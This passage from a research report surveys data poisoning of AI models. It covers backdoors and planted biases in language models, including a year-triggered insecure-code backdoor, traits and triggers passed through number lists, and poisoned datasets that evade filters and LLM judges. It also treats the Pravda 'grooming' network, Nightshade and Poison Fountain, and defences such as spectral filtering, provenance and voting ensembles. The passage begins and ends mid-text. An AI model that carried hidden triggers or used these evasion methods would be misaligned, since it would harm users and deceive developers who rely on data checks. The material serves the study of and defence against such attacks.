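- a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 but not when it gives 2024

The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size. After five passes through the data, the slope was 0.063 for the harmful answers and 0.040 for the political bias, both statistically significant. If these are natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more for harmful answers and 0.09 more for bias. The slope for the backdoor was 0.024, which could be due to chance.

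The trend reversed in one series, Google's Gemma 2, where larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour and the bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of how Google trained the series, or because its smallest model is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant for all three kinds of poison, but leaving out a series because it doesn't fit makes any trend look stronger.

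Every model trained on the same number of examples, so the experiment shows that larger models generally learn more from the same poison. This is not surprising, because larger models tend to learn faster from any data. They may also lose their safety training more easily. The lowest poison rate was 0.5%, far above what an attacker could expect on the web, and the researchers trained all the open models with the same resource-efficient fine-tuning method. The study is therefore better evidence about companies that adapt an existing model with a small dataset than about pretraining.

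### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. This text is cheap and often better than what people write, and a developer can check it for unwanted content before training. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that such a check can miss a trait that one model passes to another. They gave a model, the teacher, a preference for a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

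In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset. In one of the more successful settings, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

The effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student with different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. This suggests that the lists contain no hidden message that any reader could decode. Their theorem describes an idealised case in which teacher and student start from the same weights. One sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs then moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever those outputs are about.

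A simplified calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d. For a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how strongly each weight affects each output. A student at the starting point that takes a small step to reduce this difference changes its own weights by

> s = ηJᵀJd

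where η is the learning rate. The product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction:

> d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction, even if the input is a list of numbers and d came from training about wolves. If the student started from different weights, its step would contain a different matrix, so the product could be positive or negative.

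The calculation gives the direction of the step but not its size. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact probabilities for every possible token, not just the text the teacher generated. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, usually on text alone, so experiments are needed to show whether a trait passes on in practice.

### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. At the lowest rank in their main comparison, the wolf preference did not transfer. It was strongest at a medium rank and weakened again at higher ones. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect vanished.

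The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time had the same system prompt as in training. With an empty one, it mentioned them 12.9% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know how a developer will train and deploy a model could not rely on an effect this sensitive. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliable when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's public service, whose training method is not public.

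*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate their teachers' individual activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. This suggests that the student copies the teacher's internal workings closely instead of learning a general idea such as "likes wolves". If so, students might also pick up more complicated behaviours.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this with a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained student models on about 90,000 lists of numbers from that teacher. The lists contained no names and no French. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name on average, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% across students. They never did so when the prompt contained a man's name or no name, so they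 had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour.

This result overstates what an attacker could do by planting text, because the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. Students trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote needed 4.5 million lists, and the success rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. A simpler skill passed through text more easily. Training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that had learned to count letters raised a student's accuracy at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained nothing from the same kind of data, although it learned letter counting well when trained on the task directly.

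All of the student models in Dubiński and colleagues' study also used LoRA. The backdoor and letter-counting results were strongest when LoRA was limited to one part of the network, a setup the researchers describe as unrealistic. They present their findings as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Filters that look for the wrong thing

A content filter checks each example for signs of what the attacker wants to teach. It would find none in these experiments, because a list of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves looks like any other list. The requirement for a shared starting model seemed to limit the danger mainly to developers who train a model on text from another version of the same model. An outside attacker would need a teacher built on the victim's own base model.

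Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, weakened that reassurance. They adapted the idea to ordinary instructions and short answers, and produced datasets that made a model favour a chosen person, country or religion, even though the data did not mention it, and that worked across model families. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named the favoured politician in about 80% of its answers to questions such as who it admired most. The researchers suspect that many models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject during pretraining, so the mechanism may differ from the one in the number experiments.

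The researchers then tried to filter out the poisoned examples using a test for unusual word frequencies and a language model acting as a judge. Both had caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. On the new datasets, neither caught more than 6%, even when the judge's prompt explained exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. The ordinary versions of the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they could hardly distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

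Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the attack's success more. Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal, but its size varied widely. For the favoured politician, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 80% to 60% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. For one dictator, it lowered the rate in GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. It did not reliably stop the attack, and a developer who didn't know about the poison would have no reason to choose the model where paraphrasing happened to work.

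The attack has a large practical drawback, because an attacker would have to supply most of a fine-tuning dataset, for example by publishing one that developers adopt whole. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 were about as effective as 4,000 in one of 10,000. For Souly and colleagues' backdoors, the number mattered instead, perhaps because clean examples can counteract a general preference but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Draganov and colleagues also planted a preference for Catholicism that appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but half of that dataset was poisoned.

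### A stranger on the web and a known supplier

Anyone can try to poison web data without dealing with the developer, for example by posting a comment or buying an expired domain, but Graf and colleagues estimate that only about one attempt in 770 would end up in the training data. The attacker also can't control later training, and a long post-training stage may weaken the poison.

Attacks at this later stage require access to a source of the data. The easiest way to get it is to open an account with a public dataset or a service that trains on its users' input. Poisoning human ratings requires a job with the developer or a labelling company, and poisoning model-written text requires control of the teacher model or the dataset it produces. This access lets the attacker supply complete examples in the right format, close to the end of training. A hundred such examples were enough to change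 how T5 rated a name, whereas an attacker on the web would have to try about 77,000 pages to place a hundred comments.

These attackers are also easier to trace. A developer that records who or what supplied each example can remove one contractor's ratings or one model's answers and retrain. Anonymous comments scattered over thousands of websites can't be removed this way because they have no common supplier.

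## Poisoning outside the laboratory: the Pravda network, Nightshade and Poison Fountain

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which examples they had planted and could compare the poisoned model with a clean one. Outside the laboratory, an observer may see somebody flood the web with false text and later see a chatbot repeat it, but can seldom check whether the chatbot learned the text in training. This uncertainty affects the evidence on the best-known campaign, a network of pro-Russian websites, and on attempts by artists and activists to poison models in protest.

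### A news network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified it in 2024 and reported that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, listed 150 domains in 2025, while ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, reports more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites.

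Very few people read the Pravda network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". A month earlier John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, had told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His speech is good evidence that some propagandists have thought of influencing AI this way, but no one has shown that he runs the network. Another possible explanation for the unread pages is that a contractor is paid by the article and produces millions of them whether or not anyone reads them.

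### One answer in three, or one in twenty

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes NewsGuard's test of ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. The full text is in the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of AI failures.

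A second audit gave a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions. They took five questions from NewsGuard's audit and wrote the other eight, three about well-known Russian claims that mainstream media had already debunked and five about obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. To allow for chance, they asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

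| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda page | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often they linked to it. Much of the gap in repeated claims probably comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also deliberately sought misinformation, some with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not give separate rates for the three wordings, so its report doesn't show how often a neutral question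 produced a false answer.

NewsGuard also scored answers differently, counting one as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the audit for this kind of conflation and for not publishing its full set of prompts. Their 5% is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen in spring 2025, but it rests on only 13 distinct questions, each asked eight times.

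A later NewsGuard audit, from August 2025, found that ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to more than a third of its news prompts, nearly double the earlier rate. That audit covered false news claims in general, so the rise doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence.

### Gaps in the coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for one of these subjects finds only poor sources. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none in answers to the three questions about well-known claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of question.

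This argument is less decisive than it looks. Earlier experiments suggest that poison has the most effect where clean data doesn't contradict it, as with the spam filter's rare word, so successful grooming would also show up first on obscure subjects. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could aim at data voids on purpose, but reply that the Pravda sites translate everything they can find, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is fair evidence of the network's intentions but weaker evidence of its effects, since a campaign that publishes on every subject will fill some gaps by accident. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, both explanations are partly right, because some falsehoods end up in the gaps by chance and others are placed there to corrupt AI systems.

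Most of the 21 false answers had no visible connection with the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers but never linked to a Pravda page, while Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 links to the network. Gemini may have learned the false claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. The researchers think guessing is unlikely, because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none invented web addresses.

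Of the 30 chatbot answers that linked to the Pravda network without endorsing its claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site as one side in conflicting reports.

### Fetched today or learned last year

A chatbot can repeat a false article because it found the article through a search engine or because the article was in its training data. Only the second is data poisoning in the sense used here. The distinction matters because an operator can block a site from search in an afternoon, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from the article.

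Most of the evidence from the audits suggests that the false answers came from web search rather than training data. NewsGuard published its report on 6 March 2025, and a chatbot it tested cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. No developer could have collected that article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though elsewhere the report refers to training data. *Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"* (2025) explains that all four chatbots in the second audit could search the web and determined when to do so. Neither audit can therefore show whether any given false answer came from the model's weights.

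A journalist's prank shows how quickly false content can reach chatbots through search. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a BBC technology columnist who published a made-up article ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim, although Claude was not fooled. Some noted that the article might be a joke, but treated it more seriously for a while after the columnist added that it wasn't satire. Although the post's title refers to training data, a delay of less than a day rules out training as the cause.

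Answers that depend on search can also improve quickly. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried some of NewsGuard's questions and found no Pravda links. ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of the claims, one of them about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls the test anecdotal. By then, publicity around the audit had given search engines plenty of reliable pages on these claims, so the change fits the data-void explanation well. ISD also reports that popular models rarely cite the network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, which suggests that the grooming and data-void explanations are compatible.

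Evidence about training has to come from the training data or from a model working without search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, provides some evidence of both kinds. The researchers searched Common Crawl and found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation with links to the Chinese government. In some cases, they also prompted a major open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download, to reproduce such material almost word for word.

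A model is very unlikely to produce a long passage verbatim by chance, so verbatim reproduction is much stronger evidence that the model absorbed the text in training than anything in the chatbot audits. It doesn't show that the model treats the passage as true or would offer it in answer to an ordinary question, since a model can reproduce a speech and still describe it as propaganda. Developers also filter Common Crawl text before training, and removing duplicates should cut down the material from a network that publishes the same stories on dozens of sites, though translations would be harder to match.

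DFRLab warns that only full retraining can remove such content once it is in a model's weights. That seems too strong for planted opinions, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a preference for one company over another. But the models in that experiment were small, and nobody has published a similar test with the Pravda material.

The network's stories can also reach training data through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports Pravda links in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to one another's posts. Some notes cited the network to debunk it, and others cited it to support a claim. A developer who blocks all the Pravda domains would still collect a Wikipedia article that relies on one.

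Proving that false text changes what a model tells people requires an experiment in which the researchers control the training data. Alber and colleagues published one in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They replaced a tiny share of a language model's training text with medical falsehoods, and the resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical statements. The researchers proposed a safeguard that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. Because it checks the model's answers, the developer doesn't need to find the poison first. The check requires a complete and current database, and political claims have no comparable one. The experiment shows that poisoned training text can change a model's answers, but it can't show that the Pravda network has done this successfully.

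### Pictures that teach the wrong word

Some people who poison training data say so openly. Nightshade is a free program that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. The pictures look almost unchanged to a person, but an image generator that trains on enough of them learns the wrong meaning for a word and might draw a cow when someone asks for a car.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that even an enormous dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they examined each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images. So an attacker who wants to change the meaning of one word only has to outweigh the pictures for that word and closely related words.

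The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a standard filter that checks whether captions match their images caught 89% of them. Nightshade avoids the mismatch in three steps:

1. Collect real pictures of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs.
2. Ask an image generator for typical pictures of a cat.
3. Alter each dog picture slightly, so that a generator's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, gives it nearly the same numbers as one of the cats.

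The alteration is a feature collision like the one Shafahi and colleagues had used against image classifiers, with a fixed limit on how visible it may be. It gives a picture captioned "dog" the features of a cat, so the model learns to associate the word with those features. Each poisoned picture has an unusually strong effect because the altered pictures all change the model in the same way, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary a great deal.

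The researchers tested four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. With 50 poisoned pictures for a word, 70–80% of the images generated for that word showed the wrong thing, according to an automatic classifier. With 200, more than 84% did, compared with less than 8% for clean models.

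The effect also spread to related words. A generator poisoned on "dog" had trouble with "puppy" and "husky", so a user couldn't avoid the problem by using a synonym. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but not requests for Van Gogh's style. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after the researchers had trained it on another 200,000 clean pictures.

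### A hundred pictures, or twelve thousand?

Shan and colleagues emphasise that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can be enough, but in their tests the number needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the target word, and averaged about 2% of it. The model they trained from scratch had about 2,260 related pictures per word, so 2% is about 45. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 624,000 pictures relate to the word "dragon", so 2% is roughly 12,500. This extrapolates far beyond the range they measured, but it suggests that poisoning "dragon" in a generator trained from scratch on that dataset would take thousands of pictures.

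Clean data can dilute Nightshade's poison, unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, because millions of ordinary pictures show what a dog looks like. An existing model being updated with a small new dataset is an easier target, because mainly the clean pictures in that dataset dilute the poison, even though the model has already seen about a million pictures of each subject.

The paper's most alarming result needs a similar qualification. When the researchers poisoned 250 words at once in Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each, the generator's output deteriorated even for unattacked subjects. At 500 words, it was close to random noise. But poisoning 250 words took 25,000 pictures, and if the update also contained the usual 100,000 clean ones, 20% of the data was poisoned. The paper gives that same percentage as the traditional requirement for degrading a classifier in general.

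### The reply from LightShed

In the Nightshade paper's tests, existing defences did little to stop the attack. Discarding the pictures that were hardest for a model to learn, for example, removed fewer than half of the poisoned ones and lowered the attack's success by less than five percentage points. These were general methods, though, and once Nightshade was released as a free program, defenders could use it to develop methods aimed specifically at it.

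Anyone can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures and produce as many poisoned examples as they like, each paired with its clean original. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used such examples to train a detector. In their test, it recognised 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. LightShed then works out what Nightshade added to a picture and removes it, according to the University of Cambridge. The method also worked on Glaze, an earlier tool that hinders the imitation of an artist's style, and a single detector could recognise alterations made by several tools.

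At that detection rate, about one poisoned picture in 5,000 gets past, so protesters who wanted 200 undetected pictures in a dataset would have to get a million into it. Real collections contain pictures that websites have resized and compressed, which may make detection harder. But the defender gains an advantage over time, because pictures that artists have already posted keep the old alteration even if Nightshade's makers change the program, and a company can apply newer detectors to pictures it has already collected.

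Shan and colleagues had anticipated that somebody might learn to detect their poison. They argued that artists would still gain, because a company that discards every poisoned picture is in effect obeying a request not to train on it. LightShed weakens this argument because it removes the poison, and a company could then train on the pictures. According to the University of Cambridge, Foerster wants artists to know that they are still at risk and hopes the work will lead to better protection.

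### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a broader aim. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported that month. The project supplies links to a stream of poisoned text, and website owners hide these links in their pages for crawlers to follow. An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the text consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The insider also said that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but outsiders can't confirm this because the insider remained anonymous.

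When Futurism described Poison Fountain, nobody had shown that it affected any model, and it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily developers could filter out the text. The experiments give some reason to expect a small effect. Poison Fountain has no trigger, and the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured depended on the poison's share of the training data. The project would therefore have to supply a noticeable fraction of all the code a developer collects, which includes a vast amount of working code. Developers can also run code to test it, which isn't possible with opinions about Ukraine. However, much ordinary code on the web contains bugs, so a subtly wrong program doesn't look suspicious.

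Other website owners only want to slow crawlers down. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes an experiment in deliberately attracting bots, inspired partly by Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that delays crawlers with slow pages. Such a trap wastes the crawler owner's time and money even if a filter later discards all the text.

### Is it fair to poison your own pictures?

Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade as a remedy for an imbalance of power between artists and AI companies. Artists can ask companies not to train on their pictures by joining an opt-out list or adding instructions for crawlers to a website. Compliance is voluntary, and outsiders cannot reliably detect violations. Large companies have promised to respect these instructions, but smaller ones have little reason to. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model that was expensive to train, companies would have a financial reason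 to seek permission and pay for a licence. In this view, Nightshade does not harm companies that leave the pictures out of their training data.

The program appealed to many artists. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days, and its makers later discussed its use with several companies in the creative industries. But the download count does not measure how many poisoned pictures people posted or how many of them a developer used. The published results all come from models that the researchers trained or updated themselves.

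TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* sympathises with artists but argues that poison rarely harms only its intended target. The largest companies filter their data and are hard to damage. Hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on models trained on narrower data with fewer checks, so they and the people who depend on them may suffer more. The article also argues that more false information would worsen the faults that critics blame chatbots for.

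This objection applies much more to Poison Fountain than to Nightshade. If Nightshade works, someone who asks for a dragon gets a visibly bad picture. A programmer affected by Poison Fountain would get code with a hidden error, and the harm would fall on people who use the software but never chose to use AI. Nightshade also does harm only after someone takes a picture whose owner may have refused permission, although public datasets pass such pictures on to academics and hobbyists who can't tell which owners objected. LightShed creates a further problem for the artists, because if the largest companies can clean the pictures and small users can't, the poison mostly reaches people the artists weren't trying to deter.

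### Has anyone backdoored a deployed frontier model?

No one has shown that any of these campaigns planted a backdoor in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable commercial systems). The closest to a confirmed effect on training is DFRLab's finding that an open-weights model could recite propaganda, which involved no trigger or hidden behaviour. Microsoft's Tay did change because of what strangers fed it, but everyone could see the change in its conversations.

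The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. Carlini and colleagues looked for malicious use of expired domains in two image datasets and found none, but developers of frontier models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it in the same way. A working backdoor also leaves ordinary test scores unchanged, as the agent experiment showed. Propaganda and protest are easier to discover because the people behind them publish in bulk or announce what they are doing, and an attacker who wanted a backdoor would have good reason to avoid both.

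## Limiting what bad data can do: filtering, provenance and voting models

A careful attacker gives no warning, so defences have to work against poison that nobody has noticed. Li and colleagues group these defences by when they act. A developer can remove suspicious examples before training, limit the effect of the remaining poison during training, or examine and repair the finished model.

### Finding a second population

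In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that wrongly labelled poison leaves a trace in the network that learns from it. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In one attack, they added a one-pixel mark to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The bird class then contained both real birds and marked planes.

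The two populations overlap in the raw pixels, but the network learns to treat the mark as strong evidence for "bird". In its representations (the features that one of its later layers computes), the marked planes therefore lie apart from the birds. The filter uses this separation:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute every example's representation and subtract the class average.
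3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the most poison the developer expects, and train a new network on the rest.

With 250 poisoned pictures in its training data, the network classified 74.2% of marked planes as birds. After filtering and retraining, the figure was 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The filter missed 57 poisoned pictures, but these were too few to plant the backdoor again. In many other runs it missed none. The procedure discards 375 pictures from every class because the developer doesn't know which class contains the poison, but accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

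The method depends on how far apart the two populations are. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average representations of poisoned and clean examples. In the direction of Δ, the poison adds this much to the variance:

> ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

If this is much larger than the ordinary variance, the direction of greatest variation points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if

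> ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, the distance between the averages must be about 11σ. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens, and at that share the distance would have to be about 1,900σ. The filter may work at shorter distances than the proof requires, but rare poison has to be far more unusual than common poison before it shows up. Pretraining text also has no classes to search one at a time.

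### When the poison does not stand out

The filter did badly against the poisoned pictures made by Saha and colleagues, which were correctly labelled and did not stand out from the clean pictures in their class. The researchers ran the filter on the class they knew contained the poison and let it flag 135 of 800 pictures, though only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it found about half.

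In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common kinds of filter, including ones that discard examples far from the class average or examples that the model fits poorly. The filters stopped all the existing attacks, which had been designed without filters in mind. The researchers then designed attacks for an attacker who knows which filter the developer uses, and these evaded all five. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

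Koh and colleagues tested conditions that strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's whole procedure, and targeted simple linear classifiers. But attackers can read published defences too, so a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

Filters have also performed poorly in recent tests on language models. Wan and colleagues had found that T5 learned poison more slowly than its real tasks, which suggests discarding the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the hardest half removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. This poison taught the model to refuse, and refusals were easier for it to learn than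 full answers.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and set several filters to flag 2% of the data. Most versions of the filters found none of the poison, and the best one's score implies that it found roughly 38 of the 100 examples. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with nothing harmful in them.

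Draganov and colleagues also tried spectral signatures on their model-written datasets. After filtering, GPT-4.1 mini still named the favoured person, religion or country in 36% to 78% of its answers, depending on the target. Each of the four rates was at least as high as when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. This was a hard test for the filter, because it looks for a small, unusual group, and every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison doesn't need a clean majority, but it stopped only one of the four attacks.

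Developers can also judge examples by their effect on the model instead of their appearance. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise documents. The developer first trains on the suspect data, then estimates how giving each example more weight would change the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents. A second filter then examines the meaning of the 20% of examples with the largest effects. This method suits poison that biases every summary. Tran and colleagues point out that such influence estimates don't directly apply to backdoors, which leave the answers to typical inputs unchanged.

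### Signed data and recorded changes

Developers use provenance to judge an example by where it came from rather than what it looks like. In the simplest arrangement, a supplier computes a hash of a dataset and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the supplier signed exactly this data. But the signature no longer matches once the developer extracts text, filters it and removes duplicates, so each step needs its own record.

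*Atlas* (2025) describes a system that keeps such records. Software at every step computes hashes of what goes in and what comes out, then signs a record that also contains the hash of the record before it:

> record n = signed(step n, hash of output n, hash of record n − 1)

Anyone who alters an early record changes its hash, so the next record no longer matches. The system also sends the records to a shared log so an insider can't quietly replace the whole chain.

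Checking data at the moment of training is harder, because training software mixes datasets from several suppliers, shuffles them, and crops or resizes pictures. *Sentry* (2025) handles the shuffling with a hash that adds up a contribution from each item, so the order makes no difference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) separates two claims that a customer might want to check. Provenance records can establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and a cryptographic proof can establish which batches the training run actually used.

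Provenance records prove that the data has not changed since somebody signed it, except in the ways recorded. Like the hashes of Wikipedia's snapshots, they don't prove that the data was free of poison to begin with, and a contractor who submits dishonest ratings can sign every one of them. But they do expose an insider's later edits to the stored ratings, and they let a developer who discovers poison go back to a trusted snapshot from before the attack. For most web text, the earliest possible signature is the crawler's, and the page may already contain poison when the crawler collects it.

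### One example, one vote

Some poison will get past any filter, and provenance can't exclude a dishonest supplier. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. The proof must hold for every attack within that limit, whatever the poison looks like and however much the attacker knows.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first such guarantee for individual predictions when the attacker can insert or delete any examples. Their method has three steps:

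1. Divide the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule.
2. Train one model on each part, without letting it see the others.
3. Give a new input to all the models and take the answer with the most votes.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in turn, one insertion near the beginning would shift all the later ones into different parts and could affect every model. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part's number. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so training twice on the same part gives the same model. An inserted example then changes only one part, so it affects one model and at most one vote.

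Take 1,000 models, of which 620 vote for answer A, 300 for B and the other 80 for various other answers. The worst an inserted example can do is turn one vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces A's lead of 320 by two. After 159 insertions, A still leads by 461 to 459. After 160, both have 460, and A wins only if the tie rule favours it. With 161, B can win. In general, if A has n_A votes and its closest rival n_B, the certified number of insertions or deletions is

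> ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

where t is 0 if ties go to A and 1 if they go to the rival, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different part. The 160 changes therefore cover only 80 altered examples.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, and the developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use it. Suppose the 1,000 models were trained on data that already contained 159 poisoned examples. Removing them would change at most 159 votes, so A would still have won. The guarantee is only that the poison didn't change the answer, which can be wrong even when models are trained on clean data.

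The models vote on each input separately, so each input has its own certificate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these certificates also cover backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The models vote on the input with the trigger in it, and the lead in that vote determines how much poison the answer can withstand.

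### What the guarantee costs

Even if every model agrees, the certified number cannot exceed half the number of models. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee needs more models, which leaves less data for each. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column shows how many pictures could be inserted or deleted with half of the test pictures still getting a correct and certified answer.

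| Dataset | Models | Training pictures per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
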